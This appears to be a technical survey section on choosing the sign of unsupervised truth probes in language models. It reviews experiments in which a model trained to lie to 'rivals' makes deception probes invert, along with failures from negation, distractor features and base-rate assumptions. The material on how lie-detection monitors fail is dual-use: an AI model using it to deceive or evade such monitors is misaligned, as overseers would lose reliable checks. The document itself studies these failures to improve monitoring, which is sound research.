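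## When the chosen sign fails on other data

Labels can establish the correct sign of a probe only for the kind of examples they come from. Using the probe with that sign on other data assumes that true statements score higher there too. More labels from the source distribution reduce sampling error but don't test this assumption, because a probe can rank all the labelled source examples correctly and still rank the target examples backwards.

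### How a good validation score can mislead

Suppose a probe's score depends on two properties of a statement. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on something else, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement. The score is

$$s = a\tau + cz$$

In matching examples, the character agrees with true statements and disagrees with false ones, so $z = \tau$. In conflicting examples it is the other way round, so $z = -\tau$. With $a = 1$ and $c = 3$, the scores are:

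| | Matching | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | −2 |
| False | −4 | 2 |

The AUROC is 1 on the matching examples and 0 on the conflicting ones. A validation set with only matching examples would not reveal the problem. Flipping the probe's sign would swap the two values, so neither sign works for both kinds of example. The same happens whenever $c > a > 0$.

Adding some conflicting examples doesn't help if the researcher computes only one AUROC for the whole set. If 20% of the examples in each class are conflicting, the probe incorrectly ranks only the pairs made of a conflicting true statement and a conflicting false one, which are 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all true-false pairs. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.96, and even with half of the examples in each class conflicting it is 0.75. The researcher has to compute the AUROC of the conflicting examples separately to see the failure.

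### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which every example of one kind is matching and every example of the other kind is conflicting. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

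The true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials. Fitting a probe to ally trials alone therefore gives the same probe whether the labels are supposed to represent the true bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation, and then fitted logistic regression probes to its final layer. Over three training runs, probes fitted only to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on held-out rival trials. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

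An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. If the activations contained no information about the bit, the AUROC would be about 0.5, so the score is not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth on these trials, so the same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. One would expect this if the probe had learned to track the prescribed answer. The probe might instead track the answer the model was about to give, which the experiment can't rule out because this model almost always gave the prescribed one.

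The probes fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000, so a linear probe can still recover the bit. The comparison isn't entirely even, because these probes had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials. They may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, such a probe could read it by layer 4. This later rise suggests that the probe wasn't just reading a copied token. The reversal was also milder in a repeat of this version, where a probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.374 at layer 40.

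Perfect aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Two other models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes fitted to their ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, so their signs were still correct.

All of these probes were supervised, so the labels determined both the axis and the sign. In CCS or CRC-TPC, labels from ally trials couldn't pull the axis towards the prescribed answer, because they only choose its sign. But the unsupervised objective might still find an axis that tracks the prescribed answer, and orienting it with the ally labels would not reveal the problem.

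Another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B with instructions to deceive rivals, shows how this could happen. Jayabahu compared two probes on the same prompt, one built from that prompt's own ally trials and the other from ally trials with a differently worded instruction. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so a validation set of ally trials would have kept both signs. On rival trials, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

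Labelled rival trials would expose this failure. Reversing the first probe would raise its AUROC on rival trials from 0.080 to 0.920, but the reversed probe would get every ally trial wrong. A researcher who always knew whether the user was an ally or a rival could use a different sign for each. That would require knowing in advance when the model has a reason to lie, which is a lot to assume for a deception monitor.

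Refitting on both kinds of trial is a better repair, and it changes the axis as well as the sign. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the two fitted directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. It would have been −1 if the second probe were just the first one reversed. But the labels are hard to get because, as Jayabahu points out, people may have no labelled examples of deception from a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

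The layer also matters. In the models whose ally-trained probes reversed at the final layer, ally-trained probes at earlier layers reached an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials. A rule that picks the earliest informative layer, like the one Mallen and colleagues used, might therefore avoid some reversals, but validation on ally trials alone wouldn't show whether it had.

### Affirmative and negated statements

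A probe's sign can also reverse when a sentence contains the word "not", without any deception. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. Let $p$ be a statement's polarity, which is $+1$ if it is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated. They approximate its activation as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both polarities. True affirmative statements also lie further along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ than false ones do, but for negated statements the order is reversed.

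A probe with weight vector $w$ gives true statements a higher average score than false ones by

$$2\,\big(w^\top t_G + p\, w^\top t_P\big)$$

This is the earlier model with $z = \tau p$, so affirmative statements are matching and negated statements are conflicting. If $w^\top t_P$ is the larger of the two terms, a sign that is right for affirmative statements is wrong for negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from activations in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They used six topics, including city locations and chemical symbols, and tested each topic with directions fitted to the other five. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while the polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but close to 0% accurate on negated ones. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat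 and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

Fitting a probe only to affirmative statements produces a mixture of the two directions. If both contribute equally, the gap between true and false is twice as large for affirmative statements as with the general direction alone, and zero for negated ones. In the experiments, the mixture separated true from false affirmative statements across topics but did not work well on negated statements. Reversing the sign of such a probe would make it misclassify affirmative statements and would barely improve its results on negated ones.

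Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that the polarity-sensitive direction could represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't, so the association is present in a true statement and in its false negation. The probability that a model gives a sentence follows a similar pattern. The correlation between truth and the log probability from LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish translations, the figures were 0.95 and −0.89.

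Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to text unrelated to facts, labelled by whether the last token was likely. These probes did well on the affirmative translations but worse than chance on some datasets where likely text tends to be false. An axis that represents likelihood would therefore pass validation on ordinary affirmative statements, and the validation labels would set its sign so that "likely" counted as "true".

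In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along the same axis as their negations, but in the opposite direction. The two axes become roughly perpendicular in later layers and then line up. Model size can matter too. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B. A sign that works for both kinds of statement in one layer or model may therefore fail in another.

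The direction an unsupervised probe finds depends heavily on how the researcher builds the contrast pairs. Suppose each pair consists of an affirmative statement with truth value $\tau$ and its negation, with truth value $-\tau$. The polarity $p$ is $1$ for the affirmative statement and $-1$ for the negation, so the product $\tau p$ equals $\tau$ for both. The polarity-sensitive parts are therefore equal and cancel in the difference. After mean normalisation (with both truth values equally common), the difference is $2\tau\, t_G$, which contains only the general direction. If both texts are affirmative and differ only in the country they name, the difference is $2\tau\,(t_G + t_P)$, which is the mixture that fails on negations.

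Both papers trained CCS on pairs of statements and their negations. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, CCS reached 82.3% accuracy on new topics, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. Logistic regression reached 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. So training on such pairs doesn't make CCS reliable, even if it removes one reason for the sign to reverse.

Labelled negated statements would expose the problem if the researcher reported their AUROC separately. Reversing the sign of a purely polarity-sensitive probe would correct its scores on negated statements but make them wrong on affirmative ones. Using a different sign for each polarity could work, but this needs a reliable way to determine polarity, as Bürger and colleagues note. A sentence's polarity isn't always clear. In LLaMA3-8B, numerical comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated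 only along the general direction, as if they had no polarity. This may not hold for every model, since Marks and Tegmark found opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" in LLaMA-2-13B.

Probes can also fail to transfer between kinds of conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Poor transfer may not mean the sign is reversed, so we would need labelled examples in the longer format to tell whether reversing the probe could help.

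### What Polarity-Aware CCS calls inversion

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) propose a way to check whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements as opposites. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, sometimes by adding "not" and sometimes by rewriting it. For example, they pair "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with "Women are too emotional to lead". They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement in turn, so the probe produces four probabilities per pair. These are $p_S^+$ and $p_S^-$ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $p_H^+$ and $p_H^-$ for the harmful one.

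Their first measure, Polar Consistency, is

$$\tfrac12\Big[(p_S^+ - p_H^-)^2 + (p_S^- - p_H^+)^2\Big]\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(p_S^+ - p_H^+)\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(p_H^- - p_S^-)$$

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so the squared differences should be small. The two sign terms make the result negative if the probe prefers one statement when the text ends in "Yes" and the other when it ends in "No". The second measure, the Contradiction Index, is $p_S^+ p_H^+ + p_S^- p_H^-$. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the measures with invented probabilities:

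| | Safe-aligned | Harm-aligned | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_S^+$ | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| $p_S^-$ | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| $p_H^+$ | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| $p_H^-$ | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Polar Consistency | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.21 |
| Contradiction Index | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

In the inverted case, the average prediction is 0.74 for the safe statement and 0.69 for the harmful one, so the probe accepts both. Reversing it would make it reject both, so "inverted" here does not mean that the probe has the wrong sign. More generally, replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the squared differences in Polar Consistency unchanged and reverses both sign terms, so the result is the same for either orientation.

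A probe with the wrong sign would look like the harm-aligned case. Subtracting each harm-aligned probability from 1 gives 0.86, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.91, which are close to the safe-aligned probabilities. A harm-aligned result could mean that the model represents harmful claims as true, or only that training happened to end at the opposite sign. Telling these apart requires labels for a few of the statements.

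The measures are more useful for detecting a polarity-sensitive axis. Bürger and colleagues' formula implies that such an axis gives a statement and its negation the same score, apart from differences in the means. The probe would then accept both or reject both, which should raise the Contradiction Index. Checking this requires knowing which statements are opposites, but not which are true.

A control experiment suggests that the measures respond to negation. Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least two billion parameters, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching between the two ways of writing the pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. But even in these models, only 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. At the other layers, an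 inconsistent result may just mean that the probe didn't find a useful axis.

### When another feature is more prominent

Sometimes the axis has little to do with truth. In controlled experiments with film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. Unsupervised probes could separate positive from negative reviews on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the altered ones. CRC-TPC had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as had many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

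In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The unsupervised probes predicted this opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion more emphatically. The probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, since Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they could simply detect whether the "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

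In both experiments, the added feature was unrelated to the right answer, so labelled examples would give an accuracy or AUROC near 0.5 with either sign. A validation set in which Alice was usually right would be more misleading. Suppose a probe always predicts Alice's opinion, and Alice is right about 80% of the positive reviews and 80% of the negative ones. The validation AUROC is 0.80. If she is right about only 30% of each in the target data, the AUROC falls to 0.30. Reversing the probe would raise it to 0.70, but only because the opposite of Alice's opinion is a better guess there.

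Another experiment directly tested whether a sign chosen on one group of examples worked on another. The task was to identify the topic of a short text. The prompt began with examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and it explained that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the other half.

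Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they did well on the other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. CRC-TPC and k-means, a standard clustering method, were less affected and remained accurate on companies. Choosing the sign on all the texts would not have repaired the failed CCS probes, because a probe that follows Alice is right about half of the texts, so its accuracy is near 50% with either sign. Labelled texts about companies would show the problem only if the researcher scored them separately.

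Canavan and colleagues tested whether similar features cause problems in less artificial data, using Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model two solutions to a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K dataset, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. They attribute this difference to the professor's opinion being more prominent in the activations than punctuation or tense.

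These drops probably come from the probes' axes rather than their signs, because Canavan and colleagues gave each unsupervised probe whichever sign had the higher AUROC. They also tried to reduce the influence of such features with Cluster-Norm, which groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or CRC-TPC on the problems with a professor's opinion.

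The results on LIAR, the political statements on which CCS followed political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy, are more worrying because nobody had to insert a distracting feature. The labels for leaning and accuracy are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Almost every method's predictions still did so when the prompt asked about accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. Prompting methods failed, and so did a probe fitted to labelled number comparisons, so using labels on an easier task didn't prevent the problem.

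To detect such a probe, a researcher needs true and false statements from both the left and the right. Within each political group, a probe that tracks only leaning has an AUROC of about 0.5, because it doesn't separate true statements from false ones. Reversing its sign leaves both AUROCs at about 0.5. But if most of the true statements in the validation set come from the left and most of the false ones from the right, the pooled AUROC will be high, and the labels will set the sign so that "left-wing" counts as "true". The probe would then tend to rank false statements above true ones on any data where the false ones came mostly from the left.

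## Choosing the sign without truth labels

A labelled validation set can be unrepresentative, and people may have no labels they can trust for the questions that motivate unsupervised probing. Other ways to choose a sign each replace the labels with an assumption about the language model, the probe or the data.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Burns and colleagues describe one such method in an appendix. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "22+59=237" in group B. If the grouping is right, exactly one of these statements is true. Whichever it is, "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be false, and "Cats are mammals or 22+59=237" must be true. If the probe puts the "and" statement in group B and the "or" statement in group A, then A is the group of true statements.

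Two statements from the same group don't help identify which group is true. Suppose "Paris is in France" and "Cats are mammals" are both in group A. Joining them with "and" or "or" gives a true statement if A is the true group and a false statement if A is the false group, so the compound belongs in A either way.

| Groups of the two statements | "And" and "or" compounds if A is true | "And" and "or" compounds if A is false |
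|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, A | A, B |
| A and A | A, A | A, A |
| B and B | B, B | B, B |

The test works in principle because exchanging true and false turns "and" into "or". An "and" statement is true only when both parts are true. If the two values are swapped everywhere, it becomes false only when both parts are false, which is the rule for "or". Negation stays the same after the swap, so contrast pairs can't reveal whether a probe has swapped the values. The researcher's knowledge of what "and" means takes the place of labels.

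The test assumes that the language model works out whether compound statements are true and that the probe's axis still applies to them. Mean normalisation can also cause a problem. The conjunction of a true statement and a false one is always false, so the right answer to a question about such a conjunction is always "No". Normalising these questions as a separate dataset would remove the difference between true and false answers along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

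Comparing disjunctions with conjunctions avoids this problem. In the earlier simplified model of activations, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts before normalisation is $a_{\text{Yes}} - a_{\text{No}} + 2t$ for a disjunction and $a_{\text{Yes}} - a_{\text{No}} - 2t$ for a conjunction. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $4t$. A correctly oriented probe should therefore give disjunctions the larger difference.

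Some mistakes in the original grouping do little harm. Suppose the probe groups 90% of statements correctly, its errors are independent, and half of the statements are true. Two statements from different groups then have opposite truth values 82% of the time. Both are false in half of the remaining cases, so their conjunction is false 91% of the time. If the probe groups 70% correctly, the conjunction is false 79% of the time.

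Mistakes on the compound statements are a bigger risk. Researchers can generate as many compounds as they like, so sampling error needn't be a problem. But if the probe ranks compounds backwards, as some probes do with negated statements, adding more compounds will only make the wrong sign look more certain.

There is little experimental evidence about the test. In the workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang report using conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised, but their abstract doesn't give a success rate. *CCS on compound sentences* addresses a related question, describing about 500 evaluations of whether CCS probes transfer between simple and compound sentences. The results so far suggest that transfer is unlikely in Llama 2 70B, while Llama 3 70B shows some. The test may therefore be more useful with stronger models, but this comparison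 covers only two models.

One could also skip the grouping and join a statement to its own negation. "Cats are mammals and cats are not mammals" is false by logic alone, and the version with "or" is true. Such sentences can serve as a validation set whose labels come from logic. However, a model may represent an obvious contradiction differently from an ordinary falsehood, so the sign chosen on these sentences might be wrong for ordinary statements.

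### The model's own answers

A simpler approach is to ask the language model the same questions and choose the sign that makes the probe agree with more of its answers. This assumes that the model's answers are right more often than not.

The answers then serve as noisy labels, and the earlier formula for wrong labels applies if the model's errors are unrelated to the probe's. With the average accuracies of calibrated zero-shot and CCS (67.2% and 71.2%), a correctly oriented probe would agree with the model on 57% of the questions. By Hoeffding's bound, about 280 questions would then be enough to reduce the chance of a wrong sign to 5%, which is practical because nobody has to label them. If the probe and the model tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and the sign is easier to find.

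The model doesn't have to be very accurate. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead language models by starting the prompt with a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. An accuracy of 70.9% is still far enough above one half to give the right sign. (The researchers saw similar effects when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitation of false answers.)

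Models can be much worse at judging their own answers. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), a paper on detecting hallucinations, includes a baseline that asks the model whether its proposed answer is true. With LLaMA-2-7b-chat, this self-evaluation had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.56 on four question-answering datasets. It would tend to favour the wrong sign on the dataset where it scored 0.46, which has questions about a passage of text. LLaMA-2-7b-chat is old and fairly small, and stronger models may well do better.

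The method fails if the model systematically misreports what it represents as true. Burns and colleagues give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players have reasons to lie. Suppose an agent lies on most of the questions used to choose the sign. A probe that tracks the truth will disagree with most of the agent's answers, so the rule will reverse it. The reversed probe will then classify the lies as true.

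Occasional lies are less of a problem. If a model lies about 20% of the questions and answers the rest correctly, a good probe matches its answers about 80% of the time. The rule then picks the right sign, and the probe can flag the lies. But the researcher has to know that the model lies less than half the time. On the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, where the model answered falsely every time, the rule would have reversed a perfect probe.

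### Known base rates

Sometimes the format of the data determines how many statements are true. If a test has four options per question and one is correct, writing each option as a separate statement makes 25% of the statements true. The researcher can then choose the sign that labels the smaller of the probe's two groups "true".

Let $\pi$ be the share of statements that are true, and suppose that the probe has the same accuracy $q$ on true and false statements. With the right sign, it classifies a share

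$$0.5 + (2\pi - 1)(q - 0.5)$$

of them as true. For $\pi = 0.25$ and $q = 0.8$ this is 35%, and the reversed probe would classify 65% as true. The formula has the same form as the one for wrong labels because the rule is equivalent to labelling every statement "false" and choosing the sign that agrees more often. If half of the statements are true, both signs give 50% and the base rate is no help.

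This rule needs a sensible cut-off, but a rule that compares the options within each question does not. If exactly one of four options is true, we would expect one score to stand out at the top, as in 2.1, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.8. If the sign were reversed, that score would stand out at the bottom. The rule needs at least three options, because with two, neither stands out from the rest. It also assumes that the option that stands out does so because it is true, so an absurd option that scored far below the others could lead to the wrong sign.

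The assumption about the base rate can conflict with how contrast-pair methods work. To use such a method here, the researcher would ask "Is this option correct?" about each option, and the right answer would be "No" three times out of four. Each contrast pair would still contain one true text and one false one, but only a quarter of the "Yes" texts would be true. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) studied how this kind of imbalance affects CCS.

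Mean normalisation then removes part of the truth signal. In the simplified model, when a quarter of the answers are "Yes", the average label $\bar y$ is −0.5, so the differences within normalised pairs are $3t$ for those questions and $-t$ for the rest, instead of $2t$ and $-2t$. Three quarters of the pairs are therefore half as far from zero, and other variation can more easily push them across zero. Angsten and Hays illustrate this with a diagram in which one pair in three ends up on the wrong side, limiting accuracy to 66.7% even when CCS finds the correct axis.

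A better cut-off could repair that error, but imbalance can also make the axis harder to find. The variance of the differences along the truth direction is proportional to $1 - \bar y^2$:

| Share of "Yes" answers | Variance due to truth, relative to a balanced set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4% |

Since CRC-TPC and CCS both favour high-variance directions, they are more likely to find something other than truth as the answers become less balanced.

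Angsten and Hays tested CCS on some of the models and datasets from the original paper, removing examples with one of the two answers to create an imbalance. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, considerable losses began at 10/90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust. With one correct option in four, the split is 25/75, which is milder than either of these, so CCS might still work, but the split at which performance falls varies between datasets.

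The base rate is most informative about the sign when it is extreme, which is also when contrast-pair training is most likely to fail. Canavan and colleagues tested such a case, using probes to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B.

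Canavan and colleagues suggest roughly labelling the training examples with a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and then resampling them to restore the balance. That would make the method depend on the model's own answers again. They also warn that rebalancing could fail when another feature is more prominent than truth or when some questions have no definite answer.

In a multiple-choice test the base rate is known, but elsewhere it may be what the researcher is trying to find out. Angsten and Hays mention asking whether each of a model's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is almost always "No". A researcher who used that hope to choose the sign would be assuming that most of the plans were safe.

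### Classifiers that mostly beat chance

Statisticians face a similar problem when they combine several classifiers without knowing how reliable each one is. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, start with the predictions of several classifiers on the same unlabelled examples, each prediction being $+1$ or $-1$. They assume that the classifiers make independent errors within each class. The covariance between the predictions of classifiers $i$ and $j$ is then

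$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the balanced accuracy of classifier $i$, meaning the average of its accuracies on the two classes, and $b$ is the share of positive examples minus the share of negative ones. Two good classifiers have a positive covariance, while a good one and a worse-than-chance one have a negative covariance.

Apart from the diagonal, this matrix equals a rank-one matrix whose leading eigenvector has entries proportional to $2\pi_i - 1$. Computing that eigenvector ranks the classifiers without labels, but only up to a sign. For example, if the classes are equally common and three classifiers have balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, their pairwise covariances are 0.48, −0.16 and −0.12. Balanced accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 would produce the same covariances.

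Parisi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming, for instance, that most classifiers are better than chance. In the example, two of the three classifiers beat chance in the first solution and only one does in the second, so this assumption selects the first. They then use the eigenvector's entries as weights in a vote, which gives more accurate classifiers more weight and flips the votes of those worse than chance.

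Dawid and Skene pioneered an older method that can make a similar assumption through its starting point. As Parisi and colleagues describe it, the method alternates between estimating each classifier's error rates from a guess at the true labels and using those error rates to improve the guess. Because of label switching, the likelihood it maximises doesn't determine which class is which. Starting from the majority vote is common, and makes the method likely to settle on the solution in which most classifiers are right. The method can also stop at a poor local maximum, and the weighted vote was a better starting point.

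Unsupervised probes don't fit this approach well, because it assumes that most classifiers beat chance. That is reasonable if each classifier already has an intended meaning for $+1$. But a CCS probe has a random sign, so even if every run finds a good axis, the majority is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. The assumption makes more sense for the answers of several language models, or of one model to differently worded questions. A weighted vote of those answers could then provide the reference answers for choosing the probe's sign.

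But answers from the same model probably share many errors, which violates the independence assumption. Parisi and colleagues examine an extreme case, a "cartel" of classifiers that share the same false target. When a cartel makes up part of the group, the off-diagonal covariances correspond to a matrix with two nonzero eigenvalues instead of one, so the cartel can be detected in principle. Unlike a majority vote, their weighted vote is also robust to a small enough cartel. If all the answers come from one deceptive model, however, every classifier belongs to the cartel. Their formula then gives a single nonzero eigenvalue again, so the cartel can't be detected from the covariances.

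### Consensus weighting

Canavan and colleagues use agreement to align the probes with one another. They build an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading principal components, by adding one probe at a time. Each new probe labels the training set. If it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, it gets a weight of $+1$, and otherwise $-1$. This prevents probes with opposite signs from cancelling each other out.

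The first probe's sign is arbitrary because there is no earlier probe to compare it with. Flipping that sign would change a second probe's agreement with the first from, say, 70% of the examples to 30%, so the second probe would get the opposite weight. The same would happen to every later probe, apart from exact ties, and the final ensemble would be the negative of the original. Consensus weighting therefore reduces 128 unknown signs to one. Canavan and colleagues choose the remaining sign by AUROC, as they do for other unsupervised probes.

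This method assumes that the probes agree because they respond to truth rather than to some more prominent feature. It doesn't assume that most of them are more accurate than chance, so it can't determine the overall sign.

The same paper also weights probes by their AUROC on an easier task, the labelled number comparisons. It subtracts 0.5 from each AUROC, divides by a temperature of 0.1 and applies the softmax function, which gives positive weights that add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with 0.1. This weighting can determine the overall sign, but it uses truth labels from another task and so assumes that the sign transfers. As the paper describes it, the method also nearly discards a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 instead of reversing it, even though its axis may separate true from false statements well.

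### Scores that ignore the sign

Another option is to use a score that is the same for $w$ and $-w$. The method in *HaloScope* does this by squaring. It takes a model's answers to many questions, some truthful and some hallucinated, and subtracts the mean activation from each answer's activation $f_i$. It then finds the top singular vector $v_1$, the direction in which the centred activations vary most, and calculates

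$$\zeta_i = (f_i^\top v_1)^2$$

Replacing $v_1$ with $-v_1$ leaves this score unchanged. A more general version averages the squared projections onto $k$ singular vectors, giving more weight to those with larger singular values. Answers that score above a threshold $T$ count as hallucinated and the rest as truthful. A small neural network then learns to tell the two groups apart.

Squaring solves the problem only if hallucinated answers lie further from the centre. Du and colleagues suggest that they do, because most answers are truthful and hallucinated ones are unusual. Suppose that 80% of the answers are truthful and have a projection of −1, while the other 20% are hallucinated and have a projection of 4. The mean is zero, so the squared scores are 1 for truthful answers and 16 for hallucinated ones, as intended. If 80% were hallucinated instead, the truthful answers would score 16. If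 the two groups were the same size, they would be equally far from the centre, and the squared score could not separate them, even though the original projection would do so perfectly. In this simple case, the method also depends on a base rate.

On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the method reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. Du and colleagues describe it as needing no human annotation, but they use a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs, labelled by automatically comparing each answer with a reference answer. They use this set to choose the layer, the number of singular vectors $k$ and the threshold $T$, and don't mention using it to choose a direction. Still, if hallucinated answers were closer to the centre at some layers, those layers would do badly on the validation set and the researchers would avoid them. The labels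 could therefore help them select a layer where the assumption holds.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, including summarisation, code and mathematics. For HaloScope, the benchmark's code tries up to 15 principal components and both directions of the magnitude score, then keeps the combination with the highest AUROC on the training labels. Squaring removes the sign of the vector but does not determine whether a large score means "true" or "false". For CCS, the benchmark uses the training labels only to choose the sign.

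Other detectors get their direction from a theory about hallucination, and that direction can also be wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. In theory, the meaning varies more when the model is making things up. *HalluScan* (2026) found the reverse in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, whose false answers converged on common misconceptions while their correct answers varied more. Two other detectors in the study were also inverted, but they barely separated correct answers from false ones because their scores were nearly the same for every answer. *HalluScan* reversed all three detectors after seeing how they performed. For the two with nearly uniform scores, this can only have raised the AUROC from slightly below 0.5 to slightly above it.

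## How much supervision the labels add

Most ways of choosing a probe's sign without truth labels either rely on an assumption that can fail or reintroduce some labels. A researcher who uses labels openly still needs to know how much information they add and how much they help compared with using them to train the probe.

### Counting the choices

A sign has two possible values, so labels that settle only the sign add at most one bit of information to the probe. If the researcher has $K$ axes and uses labels to pick the best axis and its sign, there are $2K$ possible results, and the labels add up to $\log_2(2K)$ bits. More generally, if $n$ true-or-false labels could have led to any of $N$ different classifiers, then

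$$\text{information added} \le \min(\log_2 N,\; n) \text{ bits}$$

because $n$ such labels cannot contain more than $n$ bits themselves.

| What the labels determine | Possible results | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 1 |
| Sign and one of 5 principal components | 10 | 3.3 |
| Sign and one of 32 layers | 64 | 6 |
| Sign, one of 32 layers and one of 10 prompts | 640 | 9.3 |
| All of these and a cut-off among 100 scores | 64,640 | 16 |

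These are upper limits. Choosing between neighbouring layers often adds very little, because they give nearly the same answers. A supervised probe has a much higher limit, up to 4,000 bits with 4,000 labels, because every weight depends on the labels.

Labels add supervision only through choices that affect the final probe. A researcher who uses them to pick a sign at each of 32 layers and then keeps one layer has used one bit for the sign, not 32. In an ensemble, every member contributes to the answer, so using labels to choose a separate sign for each of 128 axes could add 128 bits. The consensus weighting of Canavan and colleagues leaves only one sign to choose with labels.

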